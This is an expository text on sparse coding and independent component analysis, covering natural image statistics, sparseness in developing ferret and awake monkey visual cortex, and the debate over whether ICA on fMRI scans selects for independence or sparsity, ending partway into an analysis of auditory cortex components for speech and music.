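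Baddeley also examined which filters would result from maximising kurtosis. One family was difference-of-Gaussians filters, a standard model of cells with a light-sensitive centre and an opposing surround. Their kurtosis was highest when the filter was as small as possible, the surround was barely wider than the centre, and the negative weights outweighed the positive ones. Real cells don't look like this. Among oriented filters, maximising kurtosis would always produce vertical ones, whereas the cortex contains cells for every angle.

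The filter with the highest kurtosis that Baddeley tested subtracted one pixel from its neighbour. It also had the worst signal-to-noise ratio. Neighbouring pixels usually have almost the same brightness, so subtracting them removes most of the signal, while the noise in the two pixels is unrelated and adds up. If neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.95, for instance, their difference has a tenth of the signal variance of a single pixel and twice the noise variance, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 20 times worse.

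In an earlier experiment, in 1995, Fyfe and Baddeley built a simple neural network for projection pursuit and used it to look for the filter whose output had the highest kurtosis on a collection of natural images. They reported that the method did not appear to work.

Bell and Sejnowski accept that their results vindicate Baddeley "to some extent", because very thin edge detectors dominate their high-kurtosis filters, but they dispute whether this makes the filters unlike real cells. Baddeley concluded that a highly kurtotic output means little by itself and that any account of receptive fields needs other constraints. He did not rule out that the brain uses a sparse code. Olshausen and Field add a constraint by requiring their dictionary to rebuild the whole patch with little error. A dictionary that represented only one kind of pixel difference would fail. Baddeley's objection therefore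 applies most strongly to a search that scores one filter at a time.

### How varying contrast produces heavy tails

The argument can be made exact with a scale mixture, which is a Gaussian whose variance changes from one data point to the next. Let a whitened patch be

x = √z · g

where g is a Gaussian vector with variance 1 in every direction, and z is a positive number, independent of g, that sets the variance of the patch. Take any direction w of length 1. The value along it is y = √z · (w·g), and w·g is an ordinary Gaussian variable with variance 1, whose average fourth power is 3. So E[y²] = E[z] and E[y⁴] = 3E[z²], and the excess kurtosis is

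κ = 3E[z²]/E[z]² − 3 = 3 Var(z)/E[z]²

The excess kurtosis is the same for every direction w and depends only on how much the variance changes from patch to patch, relative to its mean.

Suppose that 80% of patches are dull, with z = 0.2, and 20% are busy, with z = 4.2. The mean of z is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 4.2 = 1. The mean of z² is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 17.64 = 3.56, so the variance of z is 2.56 and the excess kurtosis of the values along every direction is 3 × 2.56, or about 7.7. That is more than twice the value for a Laplace distribution, even though the data contain no edges, sources or other features and the values within each group of patches are Gaussian along every direction.

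Any components that ICA returns from such data are therefore arbitrary. Switching from kurtosis to negentropy doesn't help, because the whole distribution is the same in every direction, not just its fourth moment. Most checks against chance don't help either, because the excess kurtosis of any component stays near 7.7 on fresh data and exceeds the best score from artificial Gaussian data if the sample is large enough. Comparison with random directions is too lenient to guard against overfitting, but it is useful here. If random directions have nearly the same kurtosis as the chosen one, the choice of direction explains little of that kurtosis.

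The formula also suggests why the smallest filters score highest. A difference of two neighbouring pixels covers the smallest area possible, while a large filter may cover several areas whose contrasts vary separately. If a filter draws equally on n such areas, the variance of its output is proportional to the average of n independent values of z. Averaging divides Var(z) by n, so the excess kurtosis falls by the same factor. In the example above, a filter that covered four areas would have an excess kurtosis of 1.9 instead of 7.7.

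Dividing each patch by its overall magnitude removes the effect. In a scale mixture with 100 dimensions, this lowers the excess kurtosis of every direction from 7.7 to −0.06. Cells in the early visual system do something similar, called divisive normalisation or contrast gain control, in which the activity of a group of neurons scales down each neuron's response.

Contrast can itself be meaningful. A person would readily label one patch sky and another twigs, and z separates the two better than any filter does. But z depends on the squares of the pixel values, so no weighted sum of the pixels can recover it. Treating its effect as evidence for a particular direction wrongly credits that direction with a property of the whole patch.

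When filters for different bands of detail are applied to a clean photograph, their outputs tend to have similar kurtosis, even if the filters are randomly generated. Adding Gaussian noise makes the kurtosis differ more from filter to filter. Software can use these differences to estimate the noise in a picture or to find a region pasted in from another picture.

### How much the edge filters gain

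Natural images fit neither a pure scale mixture nor the ICA model. In a pure scale mixture all directions would be equivalent, but in Bell and Sejnowski's data the ICA filters had higher kurtosis than the other filters. If the ICA model held, and the 144 independent components each had an excess kurtosis of about 10, a random rotation of them would have an excess kurtosis of about 0.2 on average, because combining independent sources brings them close to a Gaussian. The principal components, scaled to equal variance, are roughly a rotation of the ICA components, though not a random one, and their excess kurtosis was 3.74.

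Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, tested whether the ICA components are independent. They shuffled each component's values separately among many image patches, which keeps each component's histogram but removes any dependence between components. Values along random directions had roughly a Laplace distribution in the real images, but were very close to Gaussian after the shuffling. The shuffling would have made no difference if the components had been independent.

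Edge filters had moderately heavier tails than random ones. Eichhorn and colleagues fitted each histogram with a family of curves in which an exponent of 2 gives a Gaussian, 1 gives a Laplace distribution, and lower values give heavier tails. On grey images, the average exponent was 1.01 for random whitened directions and 0.84 for the edge filters found by ICA. Curves with these exponents have excess kurtoses of about 2.9 and 4.8. By this measure, a random direction would have about 60% of the excess kurtosis of an edge filter.

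The gain in independence was smaller still. Eichhorn and colleagues measured the total statistical dependence between the components in bits. On grey patches of 7 by 7 pixels, whitening followed by a random rotation removed 3.13 bits per component compared with raw pixels. ICA removed 0.08 bits more, or 2.4% of its total reduction, and on colour images the share was 3.2%. Larger patches gave about the same result. Bethge had earlier compared several such transforms in *Factorial coding of natural images* (2006), on patches from 2 by 2 to 16 by 16 pixels. Their results differed by 5% or less, even though their filters had very different shapes, and the extra gain from ICA was always under 2%.

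Other researchers had reported far larger advantages for ICA, about 20% on grey images and more than 100% on colour ones. Eichhorn and colleagues used the same colour images and could not reproduce the second figure. They published their code and data but could not explain the difference, because the earlier papers did not describe the estimation procedure clearly enough.

They also fitted a model that, like the scale mixture above, assumes that whitened patches form a round cloud, so no direction is special. It has two adjustable numbers, which describe how far patches lie from the centre, while ICA on the same grey patches has more than a thousand. In predicting new patches, the round model improved on random filters by 0.29 bits per component and ICA by 0.09. Modelling how the overall contrast of patches varies therefore improved prediction about three times as much as finding the best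 set of directions.

Eichhorn and colleagues acknowledge that a small gain in bits might still matter a great deal to a viewer, since subtle high-order statistics can change how a texture looks. But they doubt that ICA's gain matters in this way, because artificial patches generated from the ICA model look no more natural than patches generated from random filters. In *The Independent Components of Natural Images are Perceptually Dependent*, Bethge, Wiecki and Wichmann (2007) showed people patches of natural images with one component missing and asked them to predict its value. This should have been hard if ICA had split images into parts that are separate for human vision. The subjects found more dependence among ICA components than among the components of a discrete cosine basis, a set of smooth waves not tuned to edges.

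Sinz and Bethge (2008) found that contrast gain control can play a significant role in removing redundancy from natural images. Eichhorn and colleagues describe preliminary results in which the best combination of normalisation and oriented filters gave an improvement of about 10%, and normalisation without the oriented filters was only 2% worse. Edge filters do reflect the statistics of images, but most of the heavy tails that led people to them come from contrast.

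### Sparseness in developing ferrets

Sparse coding also makes predictions about the activity of real neurons, which researchers can test separately from the shapes of receptive fields. Recordings from V1 do show sparse activity. The cortex may have adapted to make its activity sparse, or each neuron may respond selectively for some other reason. The absolute level of sparseness can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody knows what level to expect without that adaptation.

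Berkes, White and Fiser looked instead at changes in sparseness in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* (2009). If the cortex learns a sparse code from experience, its activity should become sparser as an animal grows up. To check this intuition, they first trained a sparse coding model on natural images, and sparseness rose throughout training. They then recorded from the primary visual cortex of 15 ferrets, at ages from about 29 days, when the eyes open, to 151 days, in adulthood. Each animal watched scenes from a film for a total of 25 minutes while 16 electrodes picked up the combined activity of nearby cells.

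Sparseness fell with age on all three measures. The correlation with age was −0.65 for lifetime sparseness (over moments of the film), −0.75 for population sparseness (over recording sites), and −0.79 for the share of sites below a fixed threshold. Activity at different sites also became more interdependent as the animals matured. One would expect the opposite if the cortex were learning independent components.

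Berkes and colleagues based their second prediction on how units in a sparse code compete to explain an input. Suppose that an input of 2 equals x₁ + 1.3x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the activities of two units. The input can be explained by x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, by x₁ = 0 and x₂ ≈ 1.54, or by infinitely many combinations in which both units are active. For only one unit to end up active, the two have to suppress each other, which requires connections between them. When Berkes and colleagues weakened those connections in their model, activity became less sparse.

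Isoflurane, an anaesthetic gas, seems to have a similar effect on the cortex. Low doses disrupt signals within the cortex but leave the input from the eyes mostly intact, so anaesthesia should reduce sparseness if competition between neurons keeps the code sparse. But in three adult rats that watched a film of a walk in the woods, all three measures of sparseness rose with the dose.

Anaesthesia also lowers the overall firing rate, which complicates the comparison. Two of the measures rise if every neuron loses the same amount of background activity, even when its responses to the film stay the same. But such a shift doesn't affect the threshold measure, which also rose.

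### The reply from sparse coding

Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, showed that the ferret result does not rule out sparse coding. They worked mainly with SAILnet, a network of 250 simulated neurons that inhibit one another and adjust their thresholds to keep their average firing rate at a target. In one simulation, the neurons started with high thresholds and strong inhibition, so they rarely fired. As the network learned from natural images, the thresholds and all three measures of sparseness fell. The neurons still developed localised, oriented receptive fields that matched recordings from macaque monkeys.

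A second simulation was identical except that it started with lower thresholds and weaker inhibition, and its sparseness rose. Both networks ended with similar receptive fields and levels of sparseness. The model's parameters determine the final level of sparseness, which the network approaches from above or below depending on where it starts.

Olshausen and Field's original program behaves the same way. Zylberberg and DeWeese changed only its starting dictionary elements. If the elements start out very faint, rebuilding an image takes large weights. The program penalizes large weights, so it turns off units that add little, and activity begins very sparse. Sparseness then falls during learning. If the elements start out strong, sparseness rises.

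This is a good defence of sparse coding, but if a sparse coding model can become either more or less sparse as it learns, neither trend in a growing animal is evidence for the model. To use the trend as a test, we would need to know how a ferret's cortex is wired when its eyes open, and whether that state is sparser than the one the model would settle into. The choice of starting point also can't explain why anaesthesia makes the activity of adult rats sparser.

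The trend during development also depends on the kind of activity. Imaging in mice shows that spontaneous activity, which occurs without any visual stimulus, becomes sparser with age, the reverse of the trend in ferrets. Before the eyes open, more than 75% of the neurons in the upper layers of the visual cortex take part in each wave of activity. The share falls to 36% one day after eye opening and to 12% in adults.

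*Adaptation of spontaneous activity in the developing visual cortex* (Wosniack, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation for increasing sparseness that doesn't involve learning a code for images. Before the eyes open, some spontaneous events start in the retina and activate 20% to 80% of the recorded neurons, while others start in the cortex and activate nearly all of them. Recordings from mice 8 to 10 days old showed that the strength of the cortical events adapts to the preceding activity. In a model with this kind of adaptation, spontaneous activity becomes sparser as the connections from the eyes mature, before the animal has seen any images.

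### Recordings from awake animals

Most early reports of high sparseness in V1 came from anaesthetised animals, and anaesthesia may raise sparseness. Flashing a picture at an animal that holds its gaze still also differs from normal vision, in which the eyes move several times a second. Ito, Joana and colleagues (2022), in *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1*, recorded 217 single neurons in two awake macaques during both flashed presentation and free viewing. In each trial, a natural scene appeared while the monkey looked at the centre of the screen. The monkey then explored the scene for three to five seconds, and each fixation counted as a new stimulus.

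Of the 217 neurons, 187 raised their firing rate significantly after a fixation during free viewing, compared with 116 after a picture appeared. Individual neurons in the upper layers of the cortex also became more selective, with significantly higher lifetime sparseness for fixations than for picture onsets. The middle layers showed a similar difference that was not statistically significant, and the deep layers showed no increase. "Sparser" here means that each neuron in the upper layers responded to fewer of the things the monkey looked at, even though more neurons responded overall.

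Part of the difference may come from where the monkeys chose to look. They tended to look at objects, so the image patches in the neurons' receptive fields had higher contrast during free viewing than when a picture first appeared. But Ito and colleagues found that contrast did not account for the larger number of responding neurons. They interpret the changes as effects of predictive signals from higher brain areas.

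Berkes and colleagues also cited signals from higher areas, along with connections within V1, but they were explaining why activity was *less* sparse in awake rats than in anaesthetised ones. The two findings are compatible, because one compares waking with anaesthesia in groups of rat neurons and the other compares two ways of looking in single monkey neurons. But if feedback from the rest of the brain can make V1 activity either more or less sparse, that sparseness depends on more than the statistics of the images that reach V1.

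## Brain scans: independence, sparsity and object categories

The ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, is further along the visual pathway than the edge-detecting cells of V1. It shows different patterns of activity when a person looks at a face, a house or a shoe. Researchers can record these patterns with functional MRI while logging what is on the screen. They can then run ICA on the scan without the log and check whether its components match categories that people defined in advance.

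### How spatial ICA divides a scan

Functional MRI tracks the flow of oxygen-rich blood that follows brain activity. Spatial ICA describes the signal X at time t in voxel v as a sum of L patterns:

X(t, v) = M₁(t)C₁(v) + M₂(t)C₂(v) + … + M_L(t)C_L(v)

Each C is a map with one value for every voxel. Each M is a time course that gives the map's strength at each time point. A scan usually has far more voxels than time points, so most researchers treat the voxels, not the time points, as the data points.

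A heavy tail therefore means that a few places in the brain have much larger values than the rest, not that the pattern is rare in time. The algorithm never uses the experiment's schedule. Afterwards, the user compares the schedule with each component's time course and picks the closest match.

In *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) question why this works. They point out that there is no physical reason for different activity patterns to be independent over voxels. Earlier users of the method had argued that small, well-separated patterns are close enough to independent. Suppose each pattern is either on or off in every voxel. Two patterns are independent if one covers the same share of the other's voxels as of the whole brain. If the brain has 10,000 voxels and each pattern covers 100, independence requires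 an overlap of one voxel, so patterns with no overlap are only one voxel short. If each pattern covers 5,000 voxels, patterns with no overlap are 2,500 voxels short.

So with small maps, it is hard to tell whether an algorithm succeeds because the maps are nearly independent or because they are sparse. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes a case where it is impossible to tell. If the sources are independent, and each takes a Gaussian value with probability p and is zero otherwise, algorithms for ICA can solve the sparse dictionary learning problem, and vice versa. Such a source has an excess kurtosis of 3/p − 3, which is 27 if the source is nonzero in a tenth of the voxels.

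### Eight categories of picture

Daubechies and colleagues began with scans that James Haxby, one of their co-authors, had published with another group in 2001. Participants saw pictures of faces, houses, cats, bottles, scissors, shoes and chairs, with scrambled images as a control. Each person completed 12 runs. Each run had one 24-second block per category, with 12 seconds of rest between blocks.

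The original analysis used the labels to compute the average pattern for each category in each half of the runs, then correlated the patterns from the two halves. The correlations identified the category with 96% accuracy. Accuracy was still 94% when each comparison of two categories excluded the voxels that responded most strongly to either one.

Daubechies and colleagues then ran two ICA algorithms on the original runs, FastICA and the InfoMax algorithm that Bell and Sejnowski had used on photographs. Each returned a single component that followed the whole schedule of pictures and rest. No component followed the faces, the houses or any other category, even when the researchers joined several runs so that each category appeared more than once.

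Part of the reason may be that the categories' patterns overlap. Whitening followed by a rotation always gives maps that are uncorrelated over voxels. If the face and house maps are correlated, because much of the visual system responds to any picture, the algorithm can't return both. At best it can return what they share as one component and their differences as others, and those differences may be small compared with the noise.

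Daubechies and colleagues had to use the labels to get maps for single categories. They kept only voxels in the ventral temporal cortex, cut the runs into blocks and joined the blocks of each category into a new time series. They did this separately for the odd and even runs, which gave 16 series, and took the task-related component from each. Identifying the category from these maps was 82% accurate for FastICA and 89% for InfoMax.

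So ICA did extract maps that carry information about categories, but only after people had sorted the data by category. Without labels, it separated viewing pictures from resting but not faces from houses. The 2001 analysis shows that the difference between faces and houses was present in the scans and that a simple correlation could find it.

### What a threshold throws away

Researchers usually keep only the voxels in an ICA map that lie beyond a threshold set some distance above the mean. They describe these voxels as the region or network that the component represents, so the component's name is based on the tail of the distribution of voxel values.

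Daubechies and colleagues tested how much information lies outside the most responsive voxels. For each pair of categories, they removed the voxels that responded most strongly to either one and compared the maps over the remaining, "off-peak" voxels. Accuracy fell only to 73% for FastICA and 80% for InfoMax. The usual thresholds would have discarded more than 60% of these off-peak voxels on average, and accuracy was much lower when they used only the rest.

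The moderate values of a component can therefore carry information too, even if the search selected that direction largely because of its extreme values. Someone who looked only at the peak of the face map might call it "the face area", a name that fits the peak but leaves out the weaker activity that also distinguishes faces from houses.

Choosing a threshold has remained a problem. Varoquaux, Keller and colleagues (2010), in *ICA-based sparse features recovery from fMRI datasets*, called the step from maps to regions "still ill-controlled" and proposed a threshold that guarantees a chosen level of specificity. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Brain Network Estimation with Sparse ICA in Non-Human Primate Neuroimaging*, still described thresholding as often imprecise and arbitrary.

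### The evidence for sparsity

The maps were useful but surely not independent, so Daubechies and colleagues looked for another explanation of why the algorithms work. They built two artificial maps, each on a grid of 100 by 100 voxels with a rectangular active region, or box. Values were scattered around 2 in the box and around −1 in the background. They followed logistic distributions, which have somewhat heavier tails than a Gaussian. The researchers then gave the algorithms two different weighted sums of the maps and tested whether they could recover the originals.

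In the main series, one box covered 15% of the grid and the other 20%. The two maps are independent if the boxes overlap in 3% of the grid (15% of 20%). Daubechies and colleagues tested boxes with this overlap and boxes with none, using two spreads for the values inside the boxes in each case. The background values always had a wider spread.

| Boxes | Spread inside the boxes | Independent? | FastICA and InfoMax |
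|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of 3% | Same as background | Yes | Succeeded |
| Overlap of 3% | Half of background | Yes | Failed |
| No overlap | Same as background | No | Succeeded |
| No overlap | Half of background | No | Succeeded |

With the narrower spread, both algorithms failed on independent maps and succeeded on dependent ones. A slower ICA algorithm, which also learns the shapes of the distributions, separated the independent maps and did less well on the dependent ones, as expected of a method that looks for independence.

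Daubechies and colleagues then kept the narrower spread, moved one box gradually across the other and repeated this with boxes of other sizes. When the boxes covered 4% and 5% of the grid, both algorithms recovered the maps at every position, even with a large overlap. For medium boxes, and for large ones covering 48% and 50%, FastICA did best near the point of independence, while InfoMax succeeded only when the boxes barely overlapped. The size of the boxes mattered much more than whether the maps were independent.

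A scanning experiment with three people tested the same idea. The participants looked at the centre of a disk while two wedges of flashing checkerboard, each 120 degrees wide, turned on and off on different schedules. The wedges did not overlap in one session, overlapped by 40 degrees in another, and overlapped by more in a third. With an overlap of 40 degrees, each wedge covers a third of the disk and a third of the other wedge, so the two are independent within the disk. The visual cortex roughly preserves these proportions. Separate runs with one wedge at a time showed which voxels each wedge activated.

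Daubechies and colleagues ran ICA on three sets of voxels: those that responded to the full disk, an intermediate set and the whole brain. Within the disk's voxels, the independent arrangement had little or no advantage over the other two arrangements. In most cases, the algorithms found the active voxels more accurately as the set grew, even though the scoring favoured the smallest set. Adding voxels that respond to neither wedge makes both maps sparser and less independent. The researchers concluded that InfoMax and FastICA succeed on brain scans because they handle sparse components well, and that new methods should aim for sparsity directly.

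### The reply: check the shape of the sources

In *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) examined the distributions of the artificial maps. In an ICA model, the source is the whole map, including both box and background, but Daubechies and colleagues had matched the algorithm to the values inside the box alone. In the simulations that failed, the whole map had two peaks and an excess kurtosis close to zero.

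The version of FastICA in these simulations searches for sources by their kurtosis. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that this search cannot find the sources if they all have zero excess kurtosis. The version of InfoMax assumed that each source's distribution had a single peak and heavy tails. Both algorithms could therefore fail for reasons unrelated to whether the maps were independent or sparse.

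Calhoun and colleagues also object that moving or resizing a box changes several things at once. The box's size affects the sparsity of the map and the shape of its histogram, and its position affects the dependence between maps. They drew new sources that were independent at every size, with the same distributions as in the failed series, and mixed them with random weights instead of one fixed set. They also added a fourth size, chosen to maximize kurtosis. A direct calculation shows that kurtosis is highest when the box fills about 95% of the grid.

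The scores in the table measure separation error. Zero is perfect, and Calhoun and colleagues count anything below 0.1 as good. ICA-EBM is a more flexible algorithm that can handle heavy tails, light tails and multiple peaks.

| Share of grid in the boxes | Excess kurtosis of the two maps | FastICA | InfoMax, set for heavy tails | InfoMax, set for light tails | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
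| 4% and 5% | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 15% and 20% | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 48% and 50% | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| about 95% | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The two standard algorithms did best with the largest boxes, which gave the least sparse maps. They did badly with medium-sized boxes, where the kurtosis was near zero. ICA-EBM separated the maps at all four sizes, so the data always contained enough information to separate them. Changing one setting of InfoMax reversed its results on the large boxes.

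Calhoun and colleagues' discussion of sparsity shows that the result for the largest boxes depends on what counts as zero. A map with a 95% box is hardly sparse if zero is the background value, but very sparse if zero is the typical value inside the box. Its kurtosis is the same either way, as with the feature present in 99% of data points. The largest boxes therefore show that the algorithms don't need a small active region, though they may still need *some* small group of voxels that differs from the rest.

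The original simulations provide a cleaner comparison. The first two rows of the earlier table have the same boxes in the same positions, so the maps are equally independent and their active regions are equally small. Only the spread of values inside the boxes differs, yet the algorithms succeeded in the first case and failed in the second. The excess kurtosis, calculated from the stated distributions, is 0.78 and 0.60 for the two maps in the successful case, and 0.24 and 0.07 in the failed one. The shape of the distributions can explain the different results, but sparsity and independence cannot. Daubechies and colleagues also attributed the failure to the algorithms' assumptions about the distributions.

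Even the small boxes are weaker evidence for sparsity than they seem, because the heavy tails come from the background noise. A map with only logistic background noise has an excess kurtosis of 1.2. Adding a box that covers 4% of the grid, the region a user would want to name, lowers it to about 0.9. If the values in the box and the background were Gaussian, with the same means and variances, the two small-box maps would have excess kurtoses of about −0.13 and −0.16, so a search by kurtosis would find little even though the boxes were the same size.

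### Two sources that take turns

The two groups also disagreed about a cloud of points shaped like a tilted cross, a common picture in introductions to ICA. Daubechies and colleagues made one by giving each point a large Gaussian value along one arm and a value ten times smaller along the other, choosing at random which arm got the larger value. Both algorithms found the arms. Daubechies and colleagues argued that ICA cannot separate Gaussian sources, so it must have succeeded because the sources were sparse.

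Calhoun and colleagues replied that the sources are not Gaussian. Each one switches between a wide Gaussian and a narrow one, which makes it a scale mixture, like the image patches with varying contrast. They measured excess kurtoses of 3.1 and 3.5, so algorithms designed for heavy tails should find the arms easily.

They are right about the shape, but the sources are not independent either, because whenever one is drawn from the wide distribution, the other is drawn from the narrow one. This dependence helps the search. If the two arms are equally likely, each source has an excess kurtosis of about 2.9. After whitening, a direction halfway between the arms has the same variance whichever arm is long, so its values are exactly Gaussian and its excess kurtosis is zero. With independent sources that had the same distributions, the excess kurtosis in that direction would be 1.4. The dependence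 thus doubles the contrast between the right directions and the wrong one.

An algorithm that searches for heavy tails can thus find the right directions even when the sources are not independent, especially if they tend to be active at different times. Two brain maps with little overlap show the same pattern across space, since few voxels are strongly active in both.

### What each side established

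Calhoun and colleagues showed that the simulations failed because the algorithms did not match the distributions. The failures are therefore not evidence that ICA selects sparse sources over independent ones. Calhoun and colleagues also noted that specialists already knew ICA can fail when its assumptions about the sources are wrong and can succeed when the sources are somewhat dependent.

Their reply did not repeat the checkerboard experiment, but the same argument applies to it. A perfect on–off map that covers a third of the voxels has an excess kurtosis of −1.5. If there are ten times as many voxels and the active region stays the same, the excess kurtosis rises to 25. Real maps are noisier, but adding inactive voxels still changes kurtosis and sparsity together, and also gives the algorithm more data points. The experiment is good evidence that independence made little difference to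 these algorithms, but it can't show that sparsity made the difference rather than the shape of the distribution.

Daubechies and colleagues are still right on the more general point that a useful brain map need not be independent of the others, and that getting a good map from ICA does not show that the brain contains independent sources. The reply's title claims more than its simulations can support, because they use artificial sources that are independent by design and so cannot show whether the patterns in real brains are independent.

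Calhoun and colleagues add that maps over voxels tend to have heavy tails, whereas time courses are more likely to have light ones. Early attempts at temporal ICA, made before a version of InfoMax that could handle both kinds was available, gave unconvincing results. In the picture experiment, for example, pictures were on the screen for 24 seconds out of every 36, so a time course that matched this schedule perfectly would have light tails, with an excess kurtosis of −1.5.

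### Later comparisons on real scans

Daubechies and colleagues reported, without giving data, that more flexible ICA algorithms did not do well on their scans. Calhoun and colleagues disputed this and cited successful uses of such algorithms. In *Decoding the Encoding of Functional Brain Networks*, Xie, Douglas and colleagues ran a larger test on 304 scans of 51 people. They split each scan into 20 maps and used the maps' time courses to predict whether the person was watching a video, listening to a sound or resting.

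With a support vector machine as the classifier, sparse coding with a penalty on absolute values reached 74% accuracy, compared with 67% for FastICA, 66% for ICA-EBM and 64% for InfoMax. ICA-EBM, the flexible algorithm, therefore did no better than FastICA on these scans, although it had handled every box simulation. With a random forest instead, FastICA reached 72% and the same sparse coding method 71%, so the advantage of sparse coding depends partly on the classifier.

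Xie and colleagues also found that, among maps from the same algorithm, sparser maps predicted the task more accurately. This link disappeared when they controlled for how strongly the maps covered grey matter, white matter and the fluid around the brain. Maps with high values in the fluid, a sign of noise, predicted the task less well. Sparse maps may have done better largely because they contained less noise from places without neurons.

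Two studies reanalysed the eight-category scans. In the first, *Performance evaluation of matrix factorization for fMRI data*, Endo and Takeda (2023) split single runs into 20 or more components and found some whose time courses closely matched the block for one category. With FastICA, the best correlation was 0.93 for houses and 0.81 for faces. Each category appeared only once in a run, so a component that rose for any reason during that half-minute would match it. These matches therefore may not contradict the finding that no component followed a category. Endo and Takeda also shuffled the time points before dividing them into training and test sets, so a classifier could rely on the resemblance between neighbouring moments. With 20 components and one of their classifiers, accuracy was 87% for both principal components and FastICA, although the kurtosis of the maps was 6.9 for principal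 components and 18.7 for FastICA.

Their second study, *L1-Regularized ICA* (2024), looked for independent time courses and sparse maps. On one run from one person, its best time course followed the alternation of pictures and rest more closely than FastICA's best. FastICA's time courses had an average absolute excess kurtosis of 12.4, compared with 1.5 for the new method. The less heavy-tailed time courses were more meaningful here, as the calculation for an on–off schedule would suggest. The study tested only pictures against rest, so it doesn't show that the method can find categories.

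Other researchers combine independence and sparsity instead of treating them as rivals. The thesis *Development of ICA and IVA Algorithms with Application to Medical Image Analysis* (2018) gives each its own adjustable weight in a single objective. Li, Calhoun and colleagues tested a method called Sparse ICA, which sets many voxels to exactly zero. On artificial maps shaped like digits, its results had an average similarity of 0.96 to the originals, compared with 0.84 for both InfoMax and FastICA. The test suited Sparse ICA because the background around the digits was also exactly zero.

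A method can also work without independence or heavy tails if it has other information. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (Xu, Parkkonen and colleagues, 2026) uses differences between people. Its model assumes that everyone has the same components, with the same dependence between them, but that the strength of each component varies from person to person. If one component is twice as strong in one person as in another and the others stay the same, its variance is four times as large and its covariance with each other component doubles. With enough such differences, the covariances alone determine the components. The proof requires 70 people or other separate data sets to recover five components and 8,855 to recover 20, though Xu and colleagues find that far fewer often suffice in practice. Hyvärinen, who did much to establish the search for non-Gaussian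 directions, is a co-author.

The best evidence that an unsupervised method can find object categories in brain scans comes from a method that does not require independence. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla, 2025) analysed scans of four people who had each viewed about 10,000 photographs. It split a table of voxels by photographs into 20 components whose values could not be negative. In the ventral visual pathway, which includes the area Haxby studied, the most consistent components responded selectively to faces, places, bodies, text and food. People's ratings of the photographs supported these descriptions.

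The comparison with the eight-category scans doesn't test the algorithms fairly, because thousands of varied photographs give a method far more chances to tell categories apart than eight blocks do. Marvi and colleagues also assumed in advance that the values follow exponential distributions, which have an excess kurtosis of 6, so the heavy tails came partly from that assumption. They made the same assumption for the dorsal pathway, which helps to guide actions, and some of the components they found there were much harder to interpret.

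## Sounds in auditory cortex: speech and music

A close relative of ICA separated speech from music, although ICA had found no separate components for faces and houses in the eight-category scans. Norman-Haignere, Kanwisher and McDermott (2015), in *Distinct Cortical Pathways for Music and Speech Revealed by Hypothesis-Free Voxel Decomposition*, scanned ten people as they listened to 165 everyday sounds, such as a flushing toilet, a barking dog, a guitar and a man speaking. They gave the algorithm no information about what each sound was or where each voxel lay in the brain. One of the six components it found responded selectively to speech, and another to music.

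### Six components from 165 sounds

The data form a table with a row for each sound and a column for each of 11,065 voxels, pooled across the ten listeners. Each voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons and may include several populations that respond most strongly to different sounds. Norman-Haignere and colleagues therefore modelled the table as a sum of components, as spatial ICA does. Each component has a response profile with one number per sound, in place of a time course, and a map with one weight per voxel.

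The method first keeps only the leading principal components and whitens them. Six explained more than 80% of the variance that remained after correcting for scanner noise, and adding more made predictions of held-out data worse. The method then rotates these six to make the weights as non-Gaussian as possible. It takes two components at a time, tries a grid of angles and keeps the angle with the highest total negentropy. It stops when no rotation of any pair improves the total.

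The variance of the weights is fixed, so maximising negentropy is the same as minimising entropy. Norman-Haignere and colleagues estimated entropy directly from a histogram of the weights. Unlike a search by kurtosis, this method also detects skewed distributions and doesn't favour heavy tails over light ones.

The search covers only six dimensions, so it is unlikely to find heavy tails over voxels by chance. In Gaussian noise of this size, aiming a direction at a single voxel would raise its kurtosis by only about 6²/11,065, or 0.003. Neighbouring voxels resemble each other, so the effective number of data points is smaller, but 0.003 is small enough that the conclusion still holds.

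| Component | Strongest responses | What explains the profile | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low-frequency sounds | Acoustic measures, 86% | Low-frequency part of primary auditory cortex |
| 2 | High-frequency sounds | Acoustic measures, 76% | High-frequency parts of primary auditory cortex |
| 3 | Rapid changes over time | Acoustic measures, 68% | Near the rear border of primary cortex |
| 4 | Sounds with pitch | Acoustic measures, 67% | Near the front border of primary cortex |
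| 5 | Speech | Category labels, over 80% | To the side of primary cortex |
| 6 | Music | Category labels, over 80% | In front of and behind primary cortex |

The acoustic measures were the energy at different frequencies and the rates at which that energy varies over time and across frequencies. For the first four components, category labels explained little beyond these measures. For the last two, the labels explained much more than these measures did.

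The speech component responded at least as strongly to foreign speech as to English, although all the listeners were native English speakers, so its response doesn't depend on understanding the words. It responded next most strongly to songs with lyrics, and much more weakly to laughter and animal calls. Of the 30 sounds that produced the strongest response in the music component, 28 were music, and the other two were wind chimes and a ringtone.

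About 30 people labelled each sound's category in an online survey, so the components match categories defined independently of them. Eight of the listeners also heard new excerpts of speech and music, both intact and scrambled by cutting them into 30-millisecond pieces and reordering the pieces. Norman-Haignere and colleagues used the voxel weights from the first experiment to calculate each component's response. The speech component responded more to intact than to scrambled speech, and the music component more to intact than to scrambled music. The other four components responded almost equally to intact and scrambled sounds.

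### Why the result depends on the rotation

The six components would explain exactly as much variance after any other rotation. Let p and q be the response profiles of the speech and music components, and u and v their voxel weights. Together they contribute pu + qv to the data, and

pu + qv = ((p + q)/√2)((u + v)/√2) + ((p − q)/√2)((u − v)/√2)

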